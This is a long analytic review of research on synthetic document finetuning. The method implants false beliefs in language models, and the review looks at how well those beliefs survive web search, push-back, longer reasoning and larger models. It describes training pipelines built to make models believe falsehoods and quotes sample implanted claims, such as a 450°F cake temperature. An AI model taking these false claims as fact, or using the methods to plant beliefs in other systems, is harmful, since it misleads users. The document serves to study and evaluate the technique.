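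Slocum and colleagues also varied the source of the true account, putting it in the system prompt or having a user offer it hesitantly, state it outright or attribute it to a study. Every version substantially changed the model's answers. The system prompt had the least effect and the web search the most, and users had more effect the more confident and authoritative they sounded. The researchers report that supplying the true account worked much better than asking the model to scrutinise its beliefs, pointing out contradictions or arguing.

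This helps explain why the debates so often failed. A user can correct the model's false belief by supplying the whole true account, but Claude does not correct it through several rounds of criticism. Giving the model an alternative account seems to be more effective than giving it reasons to doubt the false one.

This seriously limits the use of SDF in deployed systems. A developer might replace a model's knowledge of a dangerous procedure with a false version, but a model that can search the web may find the true one. Slocum and colleagues conclude that developers would have to keep such models, especially autonomous agents, away from detailed evidence against the implanted claim.

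A reverse experiment is evidence against the idea that the search result lowers belief by reviving what the model learned in pretraining. The researchers gave models a search result containing the *false* universe context, and the unmodified Llama, which had never trained on the synthetic documents, largely adopted the false claim. For most classes, it moved towards the false account about as readily as the SDF model had moved towards the true one.

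If the SDF model had been returning to a stored answer, the true account should have had an advantage, because it agrees with something already in the weights. The rough symmetry suggests that this advantage was small and that both models were mostly repeating what they had just read. The comparison is coarse, though, because the researchers show the results only as bars, and a real difference would be hard to see where both effects are close to the maximum.

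### Questions that take the truth for granted

Sutradhar and Roger tested their SDF models with two further kinds of pressure, and compared them with the model they had trained to accept any claim placed in a tag in its prompt. They trained that model with prompt-conditioned SDF, which works like ordinary SDF except that the tag in front of each training document contains that document's own claim. In ordinary SDF, every document supports the same claim, so the model can store that claim in its weights. In the main prompt-conditioned run, the tags contained 1,025 different claims. The model could still learn each claim separately, but it could also learn to write as if whatever is in the tag were true, a general rule that carries over to claims it has never seen.

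Some of the documents were about true claims, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. Sutradhar and Roger also included ordinary instructions with no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant claim, to keep the model's other behaviour unchanged.

In the presupposition test, the question assumes the true account, so a model that believes the false claim has to contradict the question. One false claim was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A question might cite official Canadian sources that name Ottawa as the capital and ask the model to reconcile this with the description of New York as the capital. A less direct question mentions that New York is on the Atlantic coast and asks which ferry routes have the best views of the skyline.

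A model can easily fail the ferry question without changing its beliefs. Chat models normally help with whatever the user requests, so a model may recommend a ferry without considering where New York is. The question about Ottawa at least forces the model to address the conflict.

The replies that the judge scored as belief show how a model can deal with such a conflict. In one, the tag said that Bill Gates had founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and the user cited Apple's own history, which places its founding in Cupertino in 1976. OLMo-2-7B, a small model also trained with the prompt-conditioned method, answered that Apple had rebranded its Cupertino offices as its global headquarters in 2006, and that people had mistaken them for its birthplace ever since. The SDF model in the Kansas debate took its supporting details from its training documents, but OLMo had only one sentence in its tag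 and made up the rest. A ready supply of invented detail therefore does not by itself show that a claim is deeply implanted.

Models trained on a single claim did better than the prompt-conditioned model on this test in every class of claim.

### Two rounds of push-back

The push-back test pressures the model to change its answer while giving it almost no new information. The researchers state the claim and ask the model whether it is accurate. Whatever the model replies, the user then asks whether it is sure, says that reliable sources contradict its answer and asks it to reconsider. In the third turn, the user reports having checked authoritative references, which "clearly state the opposite", and tells the model to correct itself. The user never says what answer the references give.

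The models trained on one claim again held out more often than the prompt-conditioned model, but Sutradhar and Roger show this comparison only in a chart. They give figures for a separate run with 80 claims and four conversations about each, which did not include the single-claim models:

| Model, with the false claim in the tag | Share of conversations in which the model held the claim |
|---|---|
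| Unmodified Qwen3-8B | 0.006 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.47 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF with reinforcement learning | 0.55 |

These figures do not measure resistance to pressure alone. A conversation counts as held only if the model asserts the claim in its first reply and still asserts it after both rebuttals. The rate is therefore a product,

held = a × k

where a is the share of conversations in which the model asserts the claim at the start, and k is the share of those in which it keeps to the claim. A rate of 0.47 could come from a model that nearly always asserts the claim and gives way half the time (0.94 × 0.50). It could equally come from one that asserts the claim half the time and almost never gives way (0.50 × 0.94). For the unmodified model, 0.006 amounts to about two conversations in 320. It probably rejected most of the claims in its first reply, in which case the figure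 says next to nothing about how it responds to pressure. Reporting a and k separately would remove the ambiguity.

Sutradhar and Roger also treat hedges differently from how Slocum and colleagues treat them in the implanted belief rate. Sutradhar and Roger divide by all conversations, so a model that ends by saying the evidence is mixed counts as not having held the claim. Slocum and colleagues would discard that reply. The two studies' percentages are therefore not comparable, even where the tests look alike.

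In one successful defence, the prompt-conditioned Qwen model affirmed three times that Reed Hastings and Marc Randolph founded Netflix in Los Gatos in 1998. (They founded it in Scotts Valley in 1997.) By the end it was citing "reputable sources" of its own. It offered no new argument, but the user had raised no specific objection.

### Giving way to the user and returning to the original answer

Chat models also give up *true* answers when a user objects, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A model that drops an implanted claim under pressure may therefore be deferring to the user, in which case it would have dropped a true claim just as quickly. Similarly, the unmodified Llama in the web search experiment started with the right answer and gave it up when the context contradicted it.

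If models sometimes defer to users, that can only make an implanted belief look weaker, so it can't explain why SDF models held firm in debates. A model that usually yields to users but still insists that the Kansas amendment passed has, if anything, shown more resistance than its score suggests. But deference might explain why other models gave way. In a summary of their findings, Slocum and colleagues take the prompted models' collapse under pressure as a sign that prompting does not truly change underlying beliefs. The critique test supports that reading well, because the prompted model gave the amendment's real name and the real share of the vote. In the debate, it only apologised, which deference would explain equally well.

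Neither study reports using the same arguments or the same push-back script against true answers. The most direct control would do so. Researchers would pick true facts that the unmodified model asserts as confidently as the SDF model asserts its implanted claim, and then compare

excess = P(SDF model drops the implanted claim) − P(unmodified model drops a true answer)

under identical challenges. An excess near zero would mean that the implanted claim is no more fragile than ordinary knowledge. A clearly positive excess would mean that it is more fragile, though not yet why. To find out whether the falsity of the claim or the method of training is responsible, researchers could run SDF on true claims and challenge those too. Slocum and colleagues have already implanted 20 true claims in a smaller Llama for an experiment on internal activations, so such models are not hard to make.

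This control still would not show what replaces a claim when a model gives it up. To test that, the user could insist on a wrong answer other than the implanted one, such as telling the cake model that the right temperature is 250°F. A model that defers to the user will agree. If it instead answers 350°F, which nobody in the conversation has mentioned, it has gone back to what it learned in pretraining. The invented figures below give final answers from 100 conversations with each of three models.

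| Model | User insists on 350°F: model says 350°F | User insists on 250°F: model says 250°F | User insists on 250°F: model says 350°F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the implanted claim | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Defers to the user | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Reverts when challenged | 80 | 5 | 75 |

The second and third models give identical results when the user argues for the truth, and differ only when the user argues for something else. The same control would work for the web search experiment, using a search result that describes a third version of events, such as Kansas officials postponing the vote. An SDF model that accepted the postponement would be following its latest source, while one that answered that voters had defeated the amendment would be recalling the actual result.

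## Longer reasoning and larger models

In the debates, another model raised the objections to the implanted claim, but a reasoning model could in principle raise them itself. Developers train such models to write out a chain of thought, or *trace*, before they answer, and on hard problems the models usually do better when they write more. If an implanted claim conflicts with other information the model has learned, a longer trace gives it more chances to detect the conflict. According to Slocum and colleagues, the trace should begin by supporting the implanted claim, run into contradictions and end with the original answer. Nobody argues with the model while it produces the trace, so deference to a user couldn't explain such a change.

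On this view, more capable models should also revert more often, because they know more facts that could conflict with the claim and can follow longer chains of inference from those facts.

### Four ways to lengthen the thinking

Slocum and colleagues tested the first expectation on Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They implanted six claims (two egregious, two subtle and two before-cutoff), asked the usual open-ended questions and lengthened the thinking in four ways:

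- **Number of steps.** The prompt asks for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought before the answer.
- **Depth of analysis.** The prompt asks for increasingly long and rigorous reasoning from first principles.
- **Simulated time.** The prompt tells the model to think aloud for a stated period, from five seconds to a full working day.
- **Forced budget.** The researchers fix the exact number of thinking tokens. They cut off traces that run over, and block the token that ends the thinking in traces that fall short.

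Every version also included an instruction to think critically about the question, the reliability of the model's knowledge and possible contradictions with other facts. The experiment therefore varies how long the model scrutinises its answer, while the instruction to scrutinise it is always present.

Reasoning length had a negligible effect on the implanted belief rate, and none of the four methods lowered it consistently. The result held within each class of claim, so a fall on egregious claims was not cancelling out a rise on plausible ones. Longer reasoning also had little effect on context comparison, where the model is given both full accounts.

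The result for egregious claims is surprising, because many of them gave way when Slocum and colleagues asked Llama for a critique. The choice of claims may explain some of this. The cake claim was one of the six, and in several other experiments with two claims from each class, the egregious pair was the cake claim and the claim about "ignore below" comments in code. If the researchers used the same pair here, the model could have thought about either claim for a long time without meeting a hard contradiction. An inverse cube law of gravity gives the wrong length for Jupiter's year, but no short calculation gives 350°F as the oven temperature for a cake, and nobody can derive a habit among programmers.

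Slocum and colleagues tested a narrow range of reasoning lengths. They stopped at about 1,200 thinking tokens, roughly 900 English words, because beyond that Qwen only repeated itself until it reached the token limit. Reasoning models can write many thousands of tokens on a difficult mathematics problem, and a model that could reason productively for 20,000 tokens about an implanted belief might behave differently.

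### Changes of side within a trace

Because a flat average could hide many changes of mind in opposite directions, Slocum and colleagues checked which account the model favoured at the start and end of each trace. In each class, the model changed sides in either direction in about 10% of traces or fewer. These changes were usually towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on the more plausible ones.

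Some bookkeeping shows how much this limits the effect of thinking. Let FT be the share of all traces that start with the false account and end with the true one, TF the share that go the other way, and FF the share that favour the false account throughout. Then

share siding with the claim at the start = FF + FT

share siding with the claim at the end = FF + TF

change = TF − FT

If FT and TF are both 0.10 or lower, thinking moved each class by at most about ten percentage points after the model first took a position.

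However, a low FT doesn't show that a false start is hard to correct, because FT is a share of all traces. If 90% of traces begin with 450°F and 10% of all traces switch to 350°F, the model has corrected one false start in nine. If only 20% begin with 450°F, the same 10% means it has corrected half of them. The high rates of belief on plain questions suggest that most traces start with the false belief, but Slocum and colleagues show the shares only as bars, without exact figures for each class.

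The analysis also assumes that the traces show how the model reached its answers, though Sutradhar and Roger cite earlier evidence that they may not. A model could settle on 450°F before writing any reasoning, then write the trace to justify it.

### The cake transcript

In one trace that Slocum and colleagues publish, Qwen acknowledges that 350°F is common advice, compares it with 450°F and concludes that 450°F is the best temperature for a cake. The trace is nearly 1,000 thinking tokens long.

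The training had clearly not erased the original answer, since the model produced it unprompted. The model now treats 350°F as a common misconception and 450°F as the correct temperature. In the Kansas critique, by contrast, the SDF model never mentioned the real result.

The synthetic text may have supplied the reasons for this ranking. Slocum and colleagues give a sample from the version of their pipeline that writes chats instead of documents. A user planning a course for apprentice bakers asks for authoritative sources. The assistant replies that 450°F is "not a suggestion, but an established technical protocol" and says the heat produces a dark crust, a quick and even rise, caramelised flavours and "precise molecular interactions in batter". It also cites a real textbook, Wayne Gisslen's *Professional Baking*. Ordinary recipes usually state their oven temperature without defending it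 in this way. A model trained on thousands of texts like the sample may therefore have many arguments for 450°F and few for 350°F, however long it reasons.

### Why the length of a trace might not matter

Thinking can only draw on what the model has already stored, including what it learned during SDF. This may be why a search result with the true account changed answers so much in Slocum and colleagues' other experiments, while up to 1,200 tokens of reflection did not.

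A toy calculation suggests that longer reasoning should strengthen belief in plausible implanted claims and weaken belief in egregious ones. Suppose the model recalls n independent considerations, each favouring the claim with probability p, and goes with the majority. If p = 0.6, as it might be for a plausible claim, the model accepts the claim 60% of the time after one consideration and about 75% of the time after eleven. If p = 0.4, as it might be for an egregious claim, the figure falls from 40% to about 25%.

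The directions in which Qwen changed sides fit this pattern, but the flat results for length do not. The likely culprit is the assumption of independence. A model writes each part of a trace in light of everything before it:

p(r₁, …, rₙ | q) = p(r₁ | q) × p(r₂ | q, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

where q is the question and rᵢ is the i-th step of the reasoning. Once r₁ endorses 450°F, the later steps tend to agree with it. In the extreme case the first step decides everything, and the model sides with the claim with probability p whether it writes two steps or thirty. Slocum and colleagues' finding that a position taken early in the trace rarely changes points the same way.

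Researchers could check this by writing the first sentence of the trace themselves. If a trace that opens with an argument for 350°F usually ends at 350°F, then the opening matters more than the length. They could also sample many short traces and take a majority vote, so that the considerations count separately. The model might then reject egregious claims that it still accepts after one long trace.

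### Larger models

To test the effect of size, Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims, again two from each of the three classes, in models of 1 billion to 72 billion parameters from four open families: Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. They ran Qwen 3 with its reasoning mode both on and off.

Larger models believed the implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. Belief rose with model size on the harder tests, two-option multiple choice and context comparison. It stayed roughly flat on open-ended questions, where it had little room to rise.

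Slocum and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise better from a small amount of fine-tuning data. Size probably has two opposing effects. The original answer is more firmly established in a larger model, which should make it harder to replace, but a larger model also learns more from each synthetic document. With 40,000 documents on one claim, the second effect seems to be stronger. The first could be stronger with 500 documents, or with a claim that contradicts much of physics, and an average over six claims can't settle either case.

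Model families usually differed little, but Gemma, and Qwen 3 with reasoning off, scored about 20% lower for implanted belief on multiple choice and context comparison. If reasoning helped models recover the truth, Qwen 3 should instead score lower with reasoning on.

Llama 3 70B showed the strongest belief, but Slocum and colleagues also developed their pipeline on that model. They can't tell whether beliefs are unusually easy to implant in it or whether they had tuned the method to it. This also weakens the evidence that belief gets stronger with size within the Llama family, since the largest model may have benefited from that tuning.

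The most capable models in the study were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and the full GPT-4.1. OpenAI offers no way to train these models on plain documents, so the researchers fine-tuned them on synthetic chats. Belief was strong in all three and strongest in the full model. The tests included the warning prompt and the critique, so this result isn't limited to easy questions. Comparisons with the open models are less reliable because both the model and the training format differ. GPT-4.1 answers without a separate thinking stage, so its results are evidence about capability but not about long reasoning.

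Slocum and colleagues conclude from this that greater intelligence needn't lower a model's belief in a false claim, because by default a model doesn't question its beliefs when it answers a query. Similarly, a more skilled baker who has the wrong oven temperature in mind will still burn the cake.

### Deep beliefs or untrained doubt

The flat results may mean that SDF implants beliefs deep enough to survive reflection. Slocum and colleagues also suggest that the cause may be a lack of training, since nobody has trained these models to use their reasoning to question what they believe. Reasoning training typically rewards correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, so a model learns to catch errors in its own working but gets no reward for doubting a problem's premises. Slocum and colleagues think developers may well train future models to examine their beliefs, in order to improve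 their judgement, but that this could also remain a niche skill that few tasks reward.

The experiment can't distinguish between these readings because it lacks a case in which longer thinking is known to work. The reported results cover only the SDF version of Qwen. If a prompted Qwen had dropped the same claims as its thinking grew longer, the contrast would have supported the first reading. Common misconceptions that a model picked up in pretraining would be another useful comparison. If longer thinking never corrects those either, its failure to correct the 450°F claim is weak evidence about SDF in particular.

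Two studies of other editing methods show that reasoning can undo an edit. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) examines AlphaEdit and other methods that edit weights, and finds that they work less well on reasoning models than on general-purpose ones. An edit can make the model produce the intended next token, but the model's reasoning often leads it back to the outdated fact. *CRANE* (2026), a study of reasoning models that take images and text, gives an example in which the model explicitly rejects the edited fact in its reasoning trace because of what the image shows.

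These results count against the strongest version of the second reading, since reasoning models sometimes drop an altered fact while reasoning. But this may happen without any scrutiny of the fact. A mechanistic edit changes the answer to a narrow range of wordings, such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking is". A reasoning trace that moves on to recipes and oven settings soon reaches wordings that the edit didn't affect, where the model still gives 350°F. SDF covers those wordings too, because its documents present the claim in thousands of different ways. The picture in the *CRANE* example is also new evidence, so that case is closer to the web search experiment than to unaided reasoning.

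The comparison therefore favours SDF over mechanistic editing, but it is weaker evidence that an SDF belief would survive if the model set out to test it. The critique results for Llama give further reason for doubt, because a general request to think critically had no comparable effect on Qwen at any length. This contrast is what one would expect if the models can detect some of these falsehoods but seldom look for them, though it is only suggestive because the models and possibly the claims differ.

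Newer work does little to settle how longer reasoning and larger models affect implanted beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger measured belief with reasoning switched on, and their single-claim SDF models still applied the implanted claims to new problems. But their main results come from Qwen3-8B, which is from the same generation as the model Slocum and colleagues used but smaller, and they do not compare shorter with longer reasoning. Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 both date from spring 2025, so none of these experiments shows how well an implanted belief would hold up in a current frontier model given time to reason.

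Sutradhar and Roger expect more capable models to be harder to deceive because, they argue, such models have stronger prior knowledge, introspect better, and are better able to notice when a claim conflicts with what they know. Their prediction is about claims placed in the prompt, which a model can inspect, and they tested no model larger than 27 billion parameters. The upward trend that Slocum and colleagues found goes against this prediction, but they studied claims trained into the weights, in models that had little practice in doubting them.

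## Why implausible claims give way first

Egregious claims gave way under questioning more often than the others, but the claims were sorted into classes using rules of thumb about difficulty. For a less circular check, Slocum and colleagues measured how plausible each of the 24 claims was to Llama before SDF and compared this with how well they held up afterwards.

### Two measures of plausibility

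For the simpler measure, they prompted Llama to rate each claim from 1 to 10, where 1 means impossible, 5 means false but conceivable and 10 means true. This scale mixes up whether a claim is true with whether it could be true. A model that has learned how Kansas voted in 2022 should rate the invented result no higher than about 5, however ordinary it sounds, so plausible falsehoods may cluster near the middle of the scale.

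For the other measure, they gave Llama multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option, and recorded the probability it gave to the false one. They normalised these probabilities, presumably so that the two options add up to 1, and averaged the logarithms:

x = (1/m) × Σ log [ p_false,j / (p_false,j + p_true,j) ]

where m is the number of questions about the claim and j runs over them. The logarithm gives extra weight to questions on which the model is nearly certain. If Llama gives 450°F a probability of 0.2 on one question, 0.01 on another and 0.0001 on a third, the plain average is 0.07, but the mean log-probability is −5.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.006.

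To relate each measure to belief after SDF, Slocum and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve called a fractional logit:

predicted rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

Here x is the rating or the mean log-probability, and a and b are fitted to bring the predicted rates close to the observed ones. (The researchers call this a single-parameter model, so they may be counting only the slope b.) A straight line would suit the data less well because it can predict rates below 0 or above 1. Each fit uses 24 points, one per claim.

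### What the correlations show

| Test after SDF | Rating: printed value | Squared | Log-probability: printed value | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions | 0.178 | 0.03 | 0.634 | 0.40 |
| Two-option multiple choice | 0.137 | 0.02 | 0.388 | 0.15 |
| Context comparison | 0.575 | 0.33 | 0.572 | 0.33 |
| Warning prompt | 0.201 | 0.04 | 0.643 | 0.41 |
| Critique (text attributed to another model) | 0.732 | 0.54 | 0.625 | 0.39 |

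The plots label the printed values r, but their caption gives r² values near 0.6 for most tests. Four of the five log-probability values are close to 0.6, so the label and the caption almost certainly refer to the same numbers, and one of them is wrong. r² is the share of the variation between claims that the fit accounts for. On open-ended questions, the log-probability accounts for 40% of that variation if the printed value of 0.634 is r, or 63% if it is r², which would make r about 0.80. The squared columns in the table treat the printed values as r, which is the more cautious reading.

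The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only 24 claims. By the usual approximation, an r of 0.634 is compatible with true values from about 0.31 to 0.83, and an r of 0.178 with values from about −0.24 to 0.54. The log-probability is probably the better predictor on open-ended questions, but the ranges overlap.

Slocum and colleagues describe the rating as a relatively weak predictor. That is true for open-ended questions, multiple choice and the warning prompt, but the rating does as well as the log-probability on context comparison and better on the critique. In both of those tests the model judges a passage that sets out the false account, which is close to what it does when it rates a claim. The log-probability does about equally well on every test except multiple choice, which is odd because the measure comes from the same kind of question. One possible explanation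 is that SDF pushed most claims near the top on that test, leaving little variation to predict.

Slocum and colleagues predict the rate after SDF, not the rise from the base model's rate, which probably overstates how well the log-probability predicts the effect of training. Unaltered Llama already leans towards the false version of some after-cutoff events, so those claims would score well even if training did nothing. The log-probability measures what Llama believed beforehand, so it will predict those scores too.

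### More documents, and more varied ones

If implausible claims only need more training, models should come to believe them when given more documents. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents about each of six claims, two from each class except the after-cutoff class. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. Further documents mainly raised belief in the egregious claims and raised scores on context comparison.

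When a claim is egregious, repeating the same documents works much less well than adding new ones. In a second experiment, the researchers fixed training at about 5,000 steps of eight documents each and varied the number of distinct documents. With 40,000 documents, the model trains on each one once; with 2,000, it trains on each one 20 times. The more plausible claims did about as well with far fewer documents, but the claim about "ignore below" comments fell from 80% to 50%.

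Neither of the two egregious claims in these experiments, this one and the cake temperature, conflicts with much established science. A claim such as "2 + 2 has different answers in different places" might take many more than 40,000 documents to implant, or belief in it might level off well below 80%.

It is also harder to make a model believe implausible claims through the prompt alone. Slocum and colleagues filled a prompt with the false universe context and 20 sample exchanges, eight of which endorsed the claim. This prompt produced less belief than SDF did, especially in egregious claims. Sutradhar and Roger also report that most egregious claims are hard to implant, even though their main model had never trained on the claims they tested. The way SDF changes the weights therefore can't be the only cause of the plausibility effect.

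### Whether a strong prior resists change

These results suggest that training has less effect on a model's belief in a claim the more firmly the model rejected it beforehand. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a blog post about an experiment on two small Llama 3 models, reports nearly the opposite.

Its author measured belief with a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a statement. The probe takes the average activations for true statements, μ_T, and for false ones, μ_F, and scores a new statement with activations a as

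score = σ(w · a), where w = μ_T − μ_F

and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means that the statement's activations resemble those of true statements. Trained on translations of Spanish words, this probe classified statements from other datasets with an average accuracy of 93.5% on the 8-billion-parameter model.

The author then applied SDF with three claims from the egregious class: the false cake recipe, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and mathematics whose results depend on location. Each claim had 20 statements that it makes more likely, 20 negations of those statements, and 20 unrelated statements. For example, the dwarf planet's discovery makes it more likely that schools have updated their science curricula.

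Statements with low scores before training rose the most, and those with high scores fell the most. The rank correlation between a statement's starting score and the change in that score averaged −0.67 for the consequences and −0.39 for the negations. The author concludes that extreme confidence does not make a belief stable.

Part of this correlation may be an artefact. A score near 0 can hardly fall and a score near 1 can hardly rise, so noise alone moves extreme scores towards the middle. If the scores before and after training have the same spread and a correlation of c with each other, then

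correlation between starting score and change = −√((1 − c)/2)

If the two sets of scores were uncorrelated (c = 0), this correlation would be about −0.71, close to the reported −0.67. The unrelated statements showed no such trend, which is evidence against noise being the only cause, though their scores may have changed less.

SDF also seems to blur the distinction between true and false more generally. In the 8-billion-parameter model, plainly true statements scored 0.88 higher on average than plainly false ones before training. The gap shrank to 0.78 after training on the documents about the cake, 0.73 after those about the dwarf planet and 0.67 after those about the mathematics claim. It did not shrink after training on travel-booking dialogues or ordinary assistant conversations, but it fell to 0.75 after training on genuine mathematics problems, so falsehood is not the only possible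 cause.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found a similar decline in Qwen3-14B after SDF on documents about hidden behaviours. They used probes to compare real people, companies and drugs with invented ones that the documents never mentioned. The gap in scores narrowed from 30.0 to 9.7 percentage points, mostly because scores for the real ones fell from 76% to 60%. So high scores can fall after SDF even when no document disputes them, which would add to the negative correlation in the blog post.

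The scores for the implanted claims themselves help reconcile the blog post with Slocum and colleagues' results. The last two columns below are calculated from the rounded scores, and log-odds means ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Implanted claim | Model size | Score before | Score after | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe | 3 billion | 0.27 | 0.80 | 2.4 |
| Location-dependent mathematics | 3 billion | 0.68 | 0.89 | 1.3 |
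| New dwarf planet | 3 billion | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.8 |
| Cake recipe | 8 billion | 0.09 | 0.47 | 2.2 |
| Location-dependent mathematics | 8 billion | 0.40 | 0.94 | 3.2 |
| New dwarf planet | 8 billion | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.0 |

In both models, the cake claim started lowest and also ended lowest, even though it rose a long way. How far a claim moves and where it ends up are different outcomes, and a simple relation in log-odds allows both findings to hold:

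after = a + b × before, with b between 0 and 1

change = a − (1 − b) × before

The final level rises with the starting level, as Slocum and colleagues found, but the change shrinks. With a = 2.5 and b = 0.5, for example, a claim that starts at −4 gains 4.5 and ends at 0.5, while one that starts at −1 gains 3 and ends at 2. A strong prior against a claim therefore doesn't prevent the model's belief from moving, but the model still ends up less convinced.

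Three claims, each trained on between 40,000 and 80,000 documents, can't establish this relation. The probe's starting scores also look unreliable, because it scored location-dependent mathematics at 0.68 in the smaller model, which would make the claim more likely true than false. The author never challenged the fine-tuned models, so the experiment provides evidence about implanting claims but not about reversion.

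### Claims that never took hold and claims that gave way

A low rate of belief under challenge can mean that the claim gave way, or that it was never firmly implanted. Dividing the rate under challenge by the rate on plain questions gives the share of belief that remained. The figures below are invented.

| Claim | Plain questions | Under challenge | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
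| B | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Claims B and C have the same belief rate under challenge, but only C's rate fell much when it was challenged. If every implausible claim behaved like B, plausibility would predict the belief rate under challenge, but implausible claims would be no more fragile than plausible ones.

Some egregious claims resemble B. Their belief rates were lower on practical tasks, such as writing software for an oven, where nobody disputes the claim. A model that supports the code-comment claim only 50% of the time also has much less belief to lose. But the critique test reduced belief in egregious claims well below its level on plain questions, so some of them resemble C.

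The correlations fit this mixed picture. The log-probability predicts belief under the warning prompt (0.643) about as well as belief on plain questions (0.634), as expected if belief in implausible claims started lower and the warning reduced belief in every claim by a similar proportion. By contrast, the rating barely predicts belief on plain questions (0.178) but strongly predicts belief under critique (0.732). The critique seems to have revealed differences in plausibility that plain questions did not, which suggests genuine reversion.

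### Prior odds plus evidence

One explanation treats the model as weighing evidence. The synthetic documents count in favour of the claim, what the model learned in pretraining counts against it, and a challenge adds something more against it. In log-odds, these contributions add up:

belief under challenge = prior + training − challenge

In this invented example, training adds 6 to each claim and the same challenge takes away 3.

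| Stage | Subtle claim: log-odds | Probability | Egregious claim: log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SDF | −1 | 0.27 | −4 | 0.02 |
| After SDF | +5 | 0.99 | +2 | 0.88 |
| Under challenge | +2 | 0.88 | −1 | 0.27 |

On plain questions, both claims look well implanted. The challenge reverses the egregious claim but barely affects the subtle one, because the subtle claim had a margin of 5 and the egregious claim only 2. Weakly implanted and fragile claims therefore differ partly in degree, but plain questions can't show how large the margin is once the probability is near 1.

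The same arithmetic explains why more documents were needed and why disclaimers weakened only egregious claims. If a disclaimer or a lack of variety in the documents reduces training's contribution from 6 to 4, the subtle claim drops from 0.99 to 0.95 and the egregious claim from 0.88 to 0.50.

Taken literally, though, the sum makes the differences between claims far too sharp. The horizontal axis in Slocum and colleagues' log-probability plots runs from −30 to 0. Suppose two claims start at −25 and −5, and training adds 15 to each. They end at −10 and +10, so the model would be almost certain that the first is false and the second true. Intermediate rates, such as 80% for the code-comment claim, would be rare. The prior must therefore count for much less than it does in the sum, as in the relation with b below 1.

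The supportive prompt is a bigger problem for the idea that belief is a single running total of evidence, because it lowered belief in egregious claims although it added evidence for them. A single total also doesn't easily explain the two plausibility measures. If both captured the same prior, they should predict results on the same tests, but the rating predicts results on the critique and not on the open-ended answers.

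After-cutoff events are a further difficulty, at least in Sutradhar and Roger's experiments. A model's original training data contains no reports that contradict such events, so they should be among the easiest claims to implant. Yet the prompt-conditioned model was weak on them in every test. The researchers attribute this to the model having no prior knowledge of the events, so that it credits them to the prompt, which their score counts as a failure. If so, the model may accept an event without treating it as something it already knew. Summing the evidence for a claim misses this distinction.

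After-cutoff claims also differ in how plausible the model finds them. One of Sutradhar and Roger's is that CERN announced a new fundamental force in March 2026 that acts only on particles moving faster than 90% of the speed of light. The training data ends before that date, so it contains no report denying the announcement, but much of physics makes the claim unlikely.

### Conflict with many connected facts

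A second explanation looks at how many other things the model would have to get wrong if the claim were true. An invented referendum result contradicts the real result and a few reports about it. An inverse cube law contradicts facts about planets, satellites and tides, and each of these gives the model an opportunity to notice the problem. If a model has n relevant facts and notices a conflict with each one independently with probability c, then

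P(at least one conflict noticed) = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

With c = 0.1, the chance of noticing is 19% for two connected facts and 88% for 20. It also depends on the question, which is consistent with the gravity example, where the false law determined the answers to exercises but failed under critique.

This explanation also gives a reason why document variety should matter more for egregious claims. The documents can resolve a conflict only if they mention it, for instance by explaining why the length of the year has not changed. A set of 2,000 documents covers fewer conflicts than a set of 40,000, however many times the model is trained on it.

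Conflict with connected facts does not easily explain the results for the claims that the document experiments used. The habit of writing "ignore below" in code has few connections to anything else, and the cake temperature has only a few more. Both still needed more documents than the subtle and before-cutoff claims. Slocum and colleagues also found that pointing out contradictions seldom made models abandon a claim, and that longer reasoning did not lower belief even in egregious ones. If connected facts were the main reason implausible claims give way, they should have had the most effect under these conditions.

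The blog post adds another reason for doubt, because a model can adopt a claim without adjusting its beliefs about the claim's consequences. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the score for the false cake recipe rose by 0.38, while the average score for its consequences fell by 0.02. The mathematics claim did affect related beliefs, raising the score for its consequences by 0.16 and lowering the score for their negations by 0.26. If the links between beliefs are often as weak as in the cake example, a conflict with the model's other beliefs may not weaken a claim until a question involves both.

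Implausible claims usually affect many other things the model knows, but some affect few. The claim that the Eiffel Tower is bright green contradicts something the model knows well, but little else depends on the tower's color. The claim that water boils at 80°C at sea level affects cooking, steam engines and much of chemistry. If researchers chose pairs of claims like these with equal log-probabilities before SDF, the measured prior could not explain any difference in how well the claims survived a critique.

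### An original answer that some questions still reach

The remaining explanation extends to all claims what the gravity example suggested, that the original answer survives SDF and some questions still reach it. For a given question q, the model gives the implanted answer when

u(q) > k(q)

where u(q) is how strongly the update favours the implanted claim on that question, and k(q) is how strongly the original weights favour the original answer. Pretraining will have presented a basic scientific fact in thousands of forms, so k(q) is large for many different questions. A referendum result appears in fewer places and takes fewer forms.

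An experiment with very small updates makes it plausible that the original answer remains in the model. Slocum and colleagues reduced the rank of the LoRA matrices from 64 to 1, the smallest possible. After one pass over the 40,000 documents, belief was much weaker than usual, but after ten passes it was strong again. An update this small probably can't rewrite everything a model knows about a subject, but it could make the model favour a new answer in most contexts.

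This account explains the result of the supportive prompt better than the view that the model adds up evidence. A blunt statement that bakers use 450°F also raises the subject of baking, so it may lead the model to recall 350°F along with everything else it has read about baking. The account also suggests why the rating predicts the critique so well. Rating a claim, as Llama is asked to do, and finding an error in it, as the SDF model is asked to do, may draw on the same stored knowledge, which answering an open-ended question may not.

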